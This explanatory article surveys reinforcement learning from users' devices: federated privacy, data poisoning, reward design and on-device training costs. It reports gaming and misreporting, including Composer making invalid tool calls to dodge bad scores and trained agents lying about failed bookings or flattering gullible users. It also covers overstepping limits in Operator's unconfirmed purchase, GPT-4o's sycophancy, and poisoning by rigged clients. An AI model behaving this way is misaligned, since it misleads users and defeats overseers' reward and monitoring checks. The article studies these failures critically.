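# Federated and On-Device Reinforcement Learning from User Devices: Privacy, Poisoning and Safe Exploration

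## What it means to learn by trial and error on users' devices

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the outcome, and training makes well-scored behaviour more likely. Developers usually do this in simulators or on their own machines. Federated and on-device reinforcement learning moves this training to users' phones and computers. Real use is better evidence of what people want than any simulation, but it also involves private messages, saved credit cards and purchases that cost real money.

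### An assistant that orders groceries

*Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini opens a phone app on a virtual screen, taps through it and stops just before checkout so that the user can confirm. The feature began in March 2026 with six ride and food apps. By November, Siddiqui had found 134 apps on Google's list, though 20 appeared only in a test version of Android and some did not yet work. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had Gemini add groceries to a basket in Blinkit, an Indian delivery app, which worked after some back-and-forth. Neither article describes Gemini learning from these errands. Suppose, though, that a grocery assistant like this did learn from them, and that a user asks it for eggs, oat milk and bread by this evening.

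At each step the agent faces a *state*, which consists of the request, what is on the screen, and what the agent has done so far. It picks an *action*, such as a tap, a typed search or a question to the user. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened, say 1 if the user confirms the shopping basket and 0 if the user discards it. The record of the whole attempt is a *trajectory*. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. In a modern assistant the policy is a language model, whose parameters (billions of numbers) determine those probabilities. *Exploration* means trying an action other than the one that currently looks best, such as using a shop the agent has never used.

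A common way to improve a policy is the *policy gradient*. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that comes, with small simplifications, to this:

$$g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_h^k\mid s_h^k)\Big]\,(R^k-b)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, B for the number of trajectories and H for the number of steps in each. The term with ∇ is the direction of parameter change that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. The formula multiplies that direction by the attempt's total reward R minus a reference level b. With b at 0.5, a confirmed order makes every action in its trajectory a little more likely, and a rejected order makes every action a little less likely, including the sensible ones. The undeserved credit and blame average out only over many attempts. Chen, Zhu and colleagues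 point out in *Federated Agent Reinforcement Learning* that language models make this harder, because one action may include thousands of tokens (word pieces) of reasoning before the tap.

The sum includes only actions the agent took. An assistant that always opens the same shop gathers no evidence about the others, so it has to explore to improve.

Learning by trial and error also needs many attempts. In their main simulated experiments, Chen and colleagues drew 64 tasks in each of 210 passes, or 13,440 in all. A household that orders once a week would need more than 250 years to supply that many. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many agents are used at once because collecting enough experience through one is often prohibitively slow, and that learning ideally speeds up in proportion to their number.

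### From phone keyboards to federated learning

Google's researchers had already faced a simpler form of the problem of pooling private data with phone keyboards. What people type is excellent for training a model to predict the next word, but it includes passwords, web addresses and messages. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed leaving the text on the phones and sending the model there, which they called *federated learning*.

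Federated learning proceeds in rounds. The operator's *server* picks some of the participating devices, called *clients*, and sends them the current model. Each selected client trains the model on its own data and returns an *update*, the resulting change to the parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts the next round.

*Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017) announced that Google was testing federated learning in Gboard, its Android keyboard. When Gboard suggested a search query, the phone stored the context and whether the user clicked it. The phone trained on that history only while idle, plugged in and on free wifi. Google later used federated learning for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion too, according to *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022). *Private Federated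 Learning in Gboard* (2023) puts the size of a training round at hundreds to thousands of phones.

Researchers have since applied the idea to agents. *FedGUI* (2026) is a benchmark for federated training of agents that operate phone, web and desktop screens. Chen and colleagues' FedAgent system uses reinforcement learning to train language-model agents in a simulated shop and a simulated household.

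### What leaves the device

People use "on-device", "private" and "personal" loosely for systems that send very different things to the operator.

| Arrangement | Where training happens | What leaves the device for training |
|---|---|---|
| On-device only | The user's own phone | Nothing |
| Federated | Many phones, with a server combining the results | Updates to the model's parameters |
| Streaming | The operator's server | The interactions themselves: requests, replies, results of actions |

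Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, show that training only on the device is practical for a fairly large model. They personalised a three-billion-parameter language model on an iPhone, keeping the user's history "and everything computed from it" on the phone. However, the model learned from past records (mostly product reviews and their ratings), not by trial and error. It also knew the task before personalisation, and teaching it the task takes data from many users, which no single phone holds. "Nothing leaves" is therefore true only of the personalisation stage. The grocer still receives the order, however the assistant is trained.

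In the federated arrangement, each phone runs errands with the current policy, computes *g* from its own trajectories and sends *g* to the server. The shopping list stays on the phone, but *g* is a long list of numbers derived from it. McMahan and colleagues noted in their original paper that, in a simple model that only records which words occur, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words the user typed. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, also states that basic federated learning carries no formal guarantee of privacy. It does reduce the data the operator holds, which is a real gain, but a smaller one than the phrase "your data never leave your device" suggests.

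Streaming trains the policy on a server, but it is easy to mistake for on-device learning because the agent's tools and files may be on the user's machine. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the server hosts the policy, users' devices query it over the internet, and the interactions are sent back as training data. A separate model scores each action by what followed it, such as a complaint or an error message. Confidential keys protect the connection from outsiders, but the operator still has access to the interactions because its server has to read them to learn from them.

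Wang and colleagues tested personalisation on simulated users, whereas Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on interactions with real ones. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, retrains the model, tests the result and can release a new version about every five hours. Composer is a coding model rather than a shopping agent, but it provides evidence of reinforcement learning from paying customers, which neither the keyboard work nor FedAgent does.

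### When the policy produces its own data

McMahan and colleagues assumed a fixed set of clients, each with a fixed dataset, though they knew that real phones gain and lose data all the time. Huynh, Egan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Streaming Federated Learning with Markovian Data* that most later studies also assume data collected in advance. This assumption is tolerable for a keyboard because people write roughly the same messages whatever the next-word model predicts. So if a round of training goes badly, the operator can restore the old model, and the text on the phones is as useful as before.

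An agent's trajectories are different because they depend partly on its policy. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, express this by making the distribution of trajectories a function of the policy's parameters, which change every round. If the users sampled in one round happen to be in more of a hurry than most and accept baskets with priority delivery, the combined update makes the policy more likely to include it. The server sends the new policy to every participating phone, and in the next round most baskets include the priority fee. Users who would have liked the cheaper slot now rarely see it, so the phones collect little data for comparing the two.

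Restoring the old model does not undo the orders, and it leaves the operator with trajectories that a different policy produced. Fan and colleagues handle that kind of mismatch with importance weights, which count each trajectory more or less heavily according to how likely the policy under study is to produce it, relative to the policy that did. The weights correct the proportions of trajectories in the data but cannot add data on actions that nobody tried.

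Cursor's short cycle is partly an attempt to avoid the mismatch by training each version on data from that version or a nearly identical one. But Composer's behaviour could still distort its own training data. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data and spared it a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. Cursor caught this when monitoring showed a fall in editing. A federated operator who receives only averaged updates could not see such a fall unless the phones also reported some statistics about behaviour.

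The agent must also act to learn. Fan and colleagues contrast this with ordinary federated learning, where clients can gather data offline, and warn that interaction with real systems can be "slow, expensive, or fragile". In the grocery example, the agent gets each data point by carrying out a task in someone's account.

### Three sources of harm

Federated learning exists to reduce the danger of a curious server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the procedure but reads every message it receives, from a malicious one, which can also tamper with training. Either might work out from a household's updates that someone there has begun to buy infant formula. Training only on the device removes this exposure, while streaming data to the server creates it from the start.

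A malicious client with full control of a phone can inspect every model the server sends and interfere with the training. Fang and colleagues distinguish attackers who corrupt their own trajectories from those who send the server a crafted update. An egg producer with a few hundred rigged phones might use either method to steer everyone's assistant towards its brand. Streaming prevents crafted updates because the server computes the updates itself, but attackers can still submit fake errands and dishonest feedback. If training happens only on the device, attackers can corrupt only their own assistant.

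In all three arrangements, the agent's own experiments can do harm even when everyone involved is honest. The NZ Herald carried a Washington Post columnist's account of asking OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had logged in to grocery services that had his cards saved. Operator found eggs for $13.19 on Instacart, more than twice the price it had found elsewhere, and bought them. With the tip and fees, the bill came to $31. OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that Operator had not done so.

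This was a mistake in ordinary use. The AI Incident Database classifies it as unintentional and post-deployment, and nothing suggests that Operator was exploring to learn. But an agent that explores takes unfamiliar actions on purpose, and a federated one may do so on thousands of accounts in the same round. A stop before payment, like Gemini's, would limit the damage as long as it works, but it would not prevent mistakes earlier in the task, such as emptying a basket the user had already filled or changing the saved delivery address.

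## Turning everyday use into trajectories and rewards

In the grocery example, the reward came from the user pressing a button to confirm or discard the basket. Most interactions with an assistant do not end with a button press. Users type another message, fix the result themselves or put the phone away. A system that learns from ordinary use has to infer from these reactions how well the agent did, and mistakes in that inference can teach the agent the wrong behavior.

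OpenClaw-RL is the more fully documented attempt to turn everyday use into trajectories and rewards, while Cursor's training of Composer has the advantage of real customers. Both are streaming systems, not federated ones. In a federated system, each phone would have to do the same scoring itself.

### From a session to a training sample

Suppose the grocery assistant ran on OpenClaw-RL and a user asked it for oat milk. The assistant searches the shop, adds a carton to the basket and reports that it has finished. The user replies, "Not that one, I wanted unsweetened."

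The server receives each step as a request to the policy, with a session number that keeps different users' conversations apart. It separates *main-line turns* from *side turns*. Main-line turns, which are the agent's replies and the results of its tool calls, become training samples. Side turns are housekeeping, such as organising the agent's memory. The policy handles them as usual, but the server does not train on them.

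Each new main-line request also contains the reaction to the previous turn, either a user's reply or a tool's output. Wang and colleagues call this the *next-state signal*. A second language model, the *judge model*, scores the agent's output +1, 0 or -1 based on that output and the next state. The system can run the judge several times and take the majority score. The judge runs separately from the policy, so the user never waits for it.

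Under its instructions, the judge gives the agent +1 when the user says thanks or moves on to the next thing, and -1 when the user repeats the request, rephrases it or asks for a change. The judge may not treat a change request as a neutral new task. An unrelated follow-up gets 0, and a turn that scores 0 is left out of training unless it contains a usable correction. For tools, an error message counts against the agent and a normal result counts in its favour.

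That last rule works badly when an errand goes wrong without causing an error. If the agent adds sweetened oat milk instead of unsweetened, the shop's software accepts it, so the tool call scores +1. A tool call that emptied the user's existing basket would also score +1. When the user complains later, the judge uses the complaint to score the agent's closing message rather than the tool call that caused the problem. The judge can't catch the mistake earlier because its prompt includes the agent's output and the next state but not the original request.

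When a task's outcome can be checked, Wang and colleagues add the outcome score to the judge's scores for individual steps. On competition maths problems that an agent solved with tools, this combination reached 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the outcome score alone. For agents operating graphical screens, the gain was smaller, from 0.31 to 0.33. So the judge's votes carry information, but these tasks had known right answers, which household errands usually lack.

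### Turning a correction into word-level guidance

Training on a vote of -1 makes the whole answer less likely, including the parts that were fine. But users often say what was wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example "you should have checked the file first", which identifies the missing step.

The judge first decides whether the next state contains a meaningful correction, which a reply like "Thanks, looks good" does not. If it does, the judge condenses the correction into a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and runs the same policy over the answer it already gave, comparing the policy's probabilities with and without the hint at each token (roughly, each word). With the hint about the file, words that begin a file check become more likely and words that begin an immediate answer become less likely. Training then shifts the policy's unhinted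 probabilities towards the hinted ones, so that next time it should check the file without being told. Researchers call this *on-policy distillation*, with the hinted model as teacher and the unhinted one as student.

For each candidate word *v*, the size and direction of the push is

$$A_v = w_v\cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\log \pi_T(v)-\log \pi_{old}(v),\,-C,\,C\big)$$

Here π_old(v) is the word's probability without the hint and π_T(v) is its probability with it. The weight w_v is the unhinted probability, rescaled over the four likeliest words, the only ones the method uses. The clip limits the logarithmic gap to between -C and C, and the main experiments set C to 1. Suppose these four words share nearly all the probability, and the agent began its answer with "Done", which had a probability of 0.6 without the hint and has 0.2 with it. The gap is about -1.1, which the clip changes to -1, and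 multiplying by the weight gives a push of about -0.6. If "Checking" rises from 0.1 to 0.6, its gap of 1.8 is clipped to 1 and its push is about +0.1. The method therefore acts mostly on words the agent was already likely to write.

Wang and colleagues needed the clip because some gaps were extreme. In one experiment without it, answers grew until half of them hit the length limit, compared with a fifth when the clip was used. Vague hints cause similar trouble, so the system generates three hints and keeps the one under which the policy's most likely words overlap most with those it would choose without a hint. With randomly chosen hints, a larger model needed 16.1 sessions to adapt instead of 12.5.

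The votes and the corrections each produce a *loss*, a quantity that training tries to reduce, and the system adds the two:

$$\mathcal{L}=w_{RL}\,\mathcal{L}_{vote}+w_{OPD}\,\mathcal{L}_{hint}$$

Both weights are 1. Most turns have a usable vote, but it is a single number for the whole answer. Corrections are rarer but give feedback on every word. The second term is zero on turns without a correction.

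Companies already use the hint method in products. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a long coding session in which the model calls a tool that does not exist, gets a "Tool not found" error and continues. One error among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and trains the model, on that turn only, towards the probabilities it gives with the reminder. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations and shows the model the user's next message, unedited, instead of an explicit hint. When that message is unrelated to the answer, as when a user asks for an email and then for 27 × 4, the training signal is close to zero, as it should be.

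### Adapting to three simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw-RL on a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, all played by a language model. The student wanted homework help without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI writing. The teaching assistant rejected grading comments shorter than 100 tokens. The teacher wanted warmth, which the researchers identified by phrases such as "well done!". No user mentioned these preferences in the first message of a session. The researchers considered the policy adapted once its first reply met the user's preference in three consecutive sessions.

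The table gives the average number of sessions this took over five trials. Mem0 and Cognee store notes about the user and put them in the prompt without changing the policy.

| Method | Three users sharing one policy | A separate policy for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and corrections | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Corrections only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

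The main result, 10.3 sessions, is for the policy shared by three users. For a single user, training did no better than keeping notes, and it took eight graphics processors to train, serve and judge a four-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing helps because the three users' goals are related. Another possible explanation is that the system trains after every 16 samples, which three users produce about three times as fast as one, so each user gets more training per session. Either explanation would favour pooling experience across devices, but three users with compatible goals are an easy case.

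The preferences were also far simpler than real ones. A program can check for bold text or count tokens, and a simulated teacher keeps wanting praise in the comments when a real teacher might tire of it. Before training, one comment on a correct answer only repeated the answer, 189 hours. After training, the comment ran to several paragraphs, with emojis and praise for how neatly the student's fractions had cancelled, which counted as a success in the test.

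### Cursor's loop with real customers

Cursor began with a simpler signal than a judge's vote, which was whether a programmer accepted the code suggested by its Tab model. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the open-source training project RLinf, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. RLinf built its own version, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user does not press the Tab key within ten seconds. But it had too few users to train on, so it used a judge model's scores from 0 to 10 instead. Training raised a small model's score from 4.5 to 6.9, above that of a model about twenty times its size. Because the judge's scores were both the reward and the test, this is good evidence that the model learned to score well with the judge, but weaker evidence that programmers would like its suggestions.

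Composer, Cursor's agent, handles longer tasks than Tab, and most of its reinforcement learning happens in simulation. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company reproduces coding sessions as faithfully as it can, has the model attempt each problem several times and rewards the better attempts. Jackson and colleagues explain that simulation reproduces the computer well but not the customer using it. Training on live use is meant to fill that gap.

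Cursor's five-hour cycle starts with software in the customer's editor that records how people respond to Composer. At the end of the cycle, Cursor runs tests, including one built from its own engineers' coding sessions, and releases the new version only if nothing has got significantly worse. Jackson and colleagues say the signal from real users is noisy and that progress needs large batches. OpenClaw-RL could use batches of only 16 samples, probably because its simulated users applied the same rule in every session.

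Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. After live training, the share of agent edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no sample sizes or error margins for these figures. The effects are also hard to separate, since people may complain less about a faster agent whatever it writes. Still, the share of edits that stay is an especially useful measure, because the programmer has to keep working with the code.

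Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 30 that the tool is now called Grok Build.

### How an agent learns to game its reward

A reward is always a stand-in for what people want. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the reward without serving the purpose behind it. It requires no intention to cheat, as Composer's broken tool calls show.

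Cursor at first discarded examples with broken calls, which made such calls more likely on hard tasks. In the policy-gradient formula, a discarded attempt leaves the policy unchanged, just like an attempt that scores the reference level b. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and b is 0.5. On a task where Composer succeeds one time in five, an honest attempt scores 0.2 on average, while a broken call in effect scores 0.5. Training therefore made honest attempts less likely, and because probabilities sum to one, broken calls became more likely even though they were never rewarded. On easy tasks, honest attempts scored above 0.5 on average, so broken calls had no advantage. Once Cursor counted broken calls as failures, they scored 0, and an honest attempt with even a small chance of success became the better option.

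Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits had a similar cause. Some questions are desirable, because an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But according to Jackson and colleagues, the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions Composer asked. Cursor changed the reward function until the rate of editing stabilised.

Better models find stranger ways to earn rewards without doing the task as intended. Cursor gave Composer 2.5 artificial tasks in which it had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring. Fixes for unwanted behavior tend to accumulate. During Composer 2's training, for example, Cursor added rewards to stop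 the model from leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments and from doing everything through the command line.

### When users reward the wrong thing

Composer's tricks worked because of mistakes in the reward code. A harder problem arises when the code is correct but users approve of bad behaviour.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) examined this with simulated users and the small models of the time. The simulated users talked to a therapy chatbot, used a ticket-booking assistant, asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, or discussed politics. The conversations began from about 130,000 different openings. A language model rated each conversation from the user's point of view on a ten-point scale. The top sixteenth got a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down, and the agent trained on those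 labels.

Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings. The researchers had set the booking tool to fail every time, and the assistant learned to claim it had booked the ticket or to talk the user out of travelling. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence. In a further experiment, only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward such answers. The agent learned to treat those users about as badly as when everyone was gullible, and it behaved normally with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour because they included nothing that resembled a gullible user.

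Filtering the training data did not reliably prevent harmful behaviour. A second model vetoed harmful conversations, and by the end of the therapy experiment it rejected nearly all of them. The agent still learned the behaviour, apparently by extrapolating from mild cases that passed the filter and earned slightly better ratings than harmless ones. In the booking experiment, the veto stopped the lies about tickets, but the agent switched to discouraging travel, which the veto model did not flag as harmful.

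These users were artificial, and the conversation openings for gullible users contained cues to their gullibility. The experimenters chose the 2% figure, and it is not an estimate of how many real people would behave this way. The experiment shows only that if a small, recognisable group rewards harmful answers, a model can learn to identify that group during training.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it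 had focused too much on short-term feedback. It described its diagnosis as preliminary, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings reward.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and it released the update on the basis of the good results. It began to withdraw the update on April 28. It later committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to letting doubts about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look favourable.

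*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separates warranted agreement from *inappropriate agreement*, where the answer should have corrected or challenged the user. In three large collections of human judgements, people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, and often when the user was right. An exception appeared in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote between two answers, and which is the closest of the three to feedback from a deployed product. When an Arena user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. In a collection from annotators in five countries, designed to capture diverse values, the margin was -2.3.

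Replacing users with a judge model does not remove the pressure to agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values such as empathy and supportiveness. Under the instructions for social harmony, the judge was to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on the instructions for all 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the same model trained on instructions for the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this modest gap, and with 20 random values it was sometimes reversed. For the chosen values, the gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000. OpenClaw-RL creates this pressure more directly, because its judge is instructed to score an answer -1 if the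 user objects and demands a change, even if the answer was correct. Wang and colleagues did not test how this affects an agent's honesty.

Personal information increases inappropriate agreement even without training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the (synthetic) user before the question, such agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that larger models flatter more because they are better at inferring what the user believes. But in the profile experiment, GPT-4o Mini, a small model, shifted by 21.4 points and the much larger Claude 4.6 Opus by 0.3, which does not fit that explanation well. How a developer trains a model seems to matter at least as much as its size.

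### Do real users make gaming easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulator, though they accept that live training gives a model more to exploit. In a simulator, cheating just raises the model's score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack becomes in effect "a bug report".

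This is right for failures that users notice. Programmers revert code that does not run, and a traveller whose assistant invented a booking finds out at the airport. But Composer's users usually respond within an hour, while the traveller may have given a thumbs-up weeks before the flight. A complaint that arrives after the reward can still alert the company, though by then the policy has learned from the thumbs-up.

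Cursor's own example of the clarifying questions fits the argument less well, because each question looked reasonable to the person who received it. The fault was visible only in the overall rate of editing, where the company's monitoring detected it. Jackson and colleagues also add the condition that the reward "truly captures what users want", which is not met when reward hacking occurs.

Flattery is an even harder case because the user enjoys it. OpenAI's thumbs signal probably strengthened the behaviour, and its user comparison supported release. OpenAI did recognise the problem after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, but that change affected everyone who used the model and was conspicuous enough for people to talk about. An agent that flattered only the users who responded to it would be much harder to notice. If it misled 2% of users and half of them complained, the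 complaint rate would rise by one percentage point. If they were pleased instead, the rate would fall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement, compared with 14% of the time with those most open to it. The users most exposed to flattery are therefore among the least likely to report it.

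An operator can look for this by comparing how the agent treats different kinds of users and by measuring outcomes that do not depend on the user's mood, such as whether an edit survives or a shopper returns the goods. Federated phones would have to report these statistics broken down by the traits that make people easy to flatter, which are among the details users would most want to keep on the phone.

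## Training a language model on the device itself

OpenClaw-RL used eight graphics processors to serve, judge and train a four-billion-parameter model. A phone in a federated system would have to do all three jobs on one small chip, running on battery power and without a fan. Phones can already run models about this size, but training a model takes much more memory than running one.

### Why training takes more memory

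A language model is a stack of *blocks*, each of which transforms the output of the one before. When a model is only answering, it can discard most of a block's intermediate results, called *activations*, once the next block has run. Training needs them again for the *backward pass*, which works back through the stack to calculate how each parameter affected the result. Each parameter being trained also needs three extra numbers: a gradient, which gives the direction of change, and two running values that help set its size. A model with three billion parameters, stored at two bytes per number, takes up 6 GB of memory. Training all of them adds 18 GB for the extra numbers, plus space for the activations. Geyko and colleagues found that iOS on the iPhone 17 Pro shuts down an app that uses more than about 6 GB of the phone's 12 GB.

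The largest saving comes from leaving the model fixed and training only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces a weight matrix W with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds 4 million numbers. At a *rank* of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 32,000, and only these need gradients and running values. LoRA saves much less computation than memory, because the backward pass still has to go through the fixed model to reach the adapters in the lower blocks. It removes only about a third of the arithmetic, and on the iPhone the fixed model still took up more than 90% of each training step.

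*Quantisation* shrinks the fixed model to roughly a quarter of its size by storing each weight as a 4-bit code instead of a 16-bit number. Each group of 64 weights shares a scale and an offset for converting the codes back.

That leaves the activations. *Gradient checkpointing* keeps only the inputs to some of the blocks and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. For examples of 1,024 tokens, Geyko and colleagues fitted peak memory with the formula

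$$M(K)=\frac{aL}{K}+bK+c$$

Here L is the number of blocks (36), and K is the number of blocks between one saved input and the next. Each saved input takes a = 8.1 MB, the activations inside one block take b = 282 MB, and everything else takes c = 3.61 GB. Saving the input to every block (K = 1) gives 4.2 GB, close to the 4.1 GB measured in the paper's main memory test. Keeping all activations (K = 36) would take nearly 14 GB. Recomputing activations instead of keeping them slowed training by 15 to 23%.

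Training can use much less memory if the user can wait longer. In *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, Song and Tang (2025) kept the compressed weights in an iPhone 15 Pro Max's storage and loaded each block only when it was needed. They trained a four-billion-parameter model in about 1 GB of memory, but one step on 256 tokens took 29 seconds. Their three-billion-parameter model took about six times as long per token as the one on the iPhone 17 Pro, partly because the phone is older. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) brings similar memory-saving methods to Android.

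Song and Tang also tried MeZO, which avoids the backward pass by changing the parameters slightly at random and measuring the effect. Each step was faster, but in a server simulation the model was worse after 100,000 MeZO steps than after 1,000 ordinary ones.

### Complete training runs on an iPhone

Earlier phone studies of multi-billion-parameter models timed individual steps. In October 2026, Geyko and colleagues reported measurements of complete runs lasting hours, which matter because phones slow down as they overheat. Their three-billion-parameter model began training at 166 tokens per second and settled at 83 to 89, with half of the slowdown occurring within about six minutes. They tried pausing after every step and training in ten-minute bursts, but every schedule completed fewer steps per hour than continuous training.

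Once the phone was hot, training predictably took about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules per token. Three passes through one user's 405 product reviews took an hour and three-quarters and used 47% of a battery charge. With a history of 987 reviews, a fully charged phone shut down just over halfway through training.

These figures depend on a software fix. The backward pass reads the weight matrices in the opposite direction from ordinary use, so it needs its own low-level routine. Apple's MLX software included a fast one, but it had errors and nothing in the program called it. Geyko and colleagues fixed it, which made a complete run 1.47 times faster and cut its energy use by a third. Nine of the ten other packages they examined had no fast version of this routine. Training on phones may therefore become faster and use less energy without any change in hardware.

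Personal adapters trained on the phone performed about as well as those trained on a server. On a movie-tagging test with 100 users, the phone-trained adapters raised accuracy from 36.6% to 48.6%, while the server-trained ones raised it from 36.1% to 48.8%. All of this was supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, because every past record came with the right answer.

### What one reinforcement step would cost

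An agent that learns by trial and error has no right answers to copy, so it needs attempts and scores before it can train. The training part is similar arithmetic, since the policy gradient also needs a forward and a backward pass over each attempt. The iPhone figures therefore give a reasonable estimate for a step that uses eight attempts of 1,000 tokens each:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
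|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 8 × 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Time | 8,000 × 0.01 s | 80 s |
| Energy | 8,000 × 0.04 J | 320 J |
| Share of a 55.6 kJ battery | 320 ÷ 55,600 | 0.6% |

A full charge would be enough for about 160 such steps if generating and scoring the attempts used no energy. *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (Dong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured a four-billion-parameter model running on a Xiaomi 17's dedicated AI processor. The model read 900 to 1,500 tokens per second but wrote only 18 to 20, because it can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. If the agent wrote all 8,000 tokens itself, the attempts would take about seven minutes, five times as long as training on them. A judge that wrote 512 tokens about each attempt would add three to four minutes.

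An agent that operates a phone's screen reads more tokens than it writes, which saves writing time, but each attempt uses many more tokens overall. One standard design Dong and colleagues examined averaged 11,400 tokens per action. Their own compressed design needed about 1,830, which is still more than the longest examples in the iPhone study. With that design, an errand of ten actions would use nearly 19,000 tokens. Training on eight such errands would take about 25 minutes and 11% of the battery, if the phone had enough memory for the longer inputs.

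The agent would also learn nothing from many of those attempts. Dong and colleagues' agent completed 37.7% of easy tasks in its best configuration but only 7.3% of medium and hard ones. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, uses the average score of a group of attempts as the reference level b. If all eight attempts in a group fail, each one scores the average and the policy doesn't change. With a 7.3% chance of success on each attempt, that would happen more than half the time.

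Real users also usually score one attempt at a task rather than eight. Someone who asks for groceries reacts to one basket. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training on one attempt per task can miss better behaviour. Its method restarts the task from a saved copy, makes further attempts and has the model score them itself, using the user's real feedback as a reference. This suits work on files, which a device can copy, but an online shop's stock and prices are harder to copy. The model's own scores may also be wrong.

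Memory is another constraint if the agent stays available during training. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2025), in *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management*, found that keeping 10,000 to 20,000 tokens of a session in memory took 500 MB to 1 GB on a Samsung Galaxy S25, in addition to the model. A phone could avoid running the agent and training at the same time by collecting attempts during the day and training at night. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a server method that comes close to this, generating attempts in only four rounds over 4,096 updates. The drawback is that most updates then use attempts from an outdated version of the policy.

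### When the user and the trainer share one processor

In *LOCAL*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs the whole reinforcement learning loop on one device while the agent keeps working. The device is a computer with a 24 GB graphics card, so it has far more memory and power than a phone. A seven-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB of the card's memory. Serving the user's requests, running a judge that scores next-state signals, and training the adapter must share the remaining memory and the same processor.

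LOCAL's scheduler runs one job at a time and always takes the user's requests first. It can't stop a calculation midway, so it divides background work into short pieces. A piece may start only if no request is waiting and it meets two conditions:

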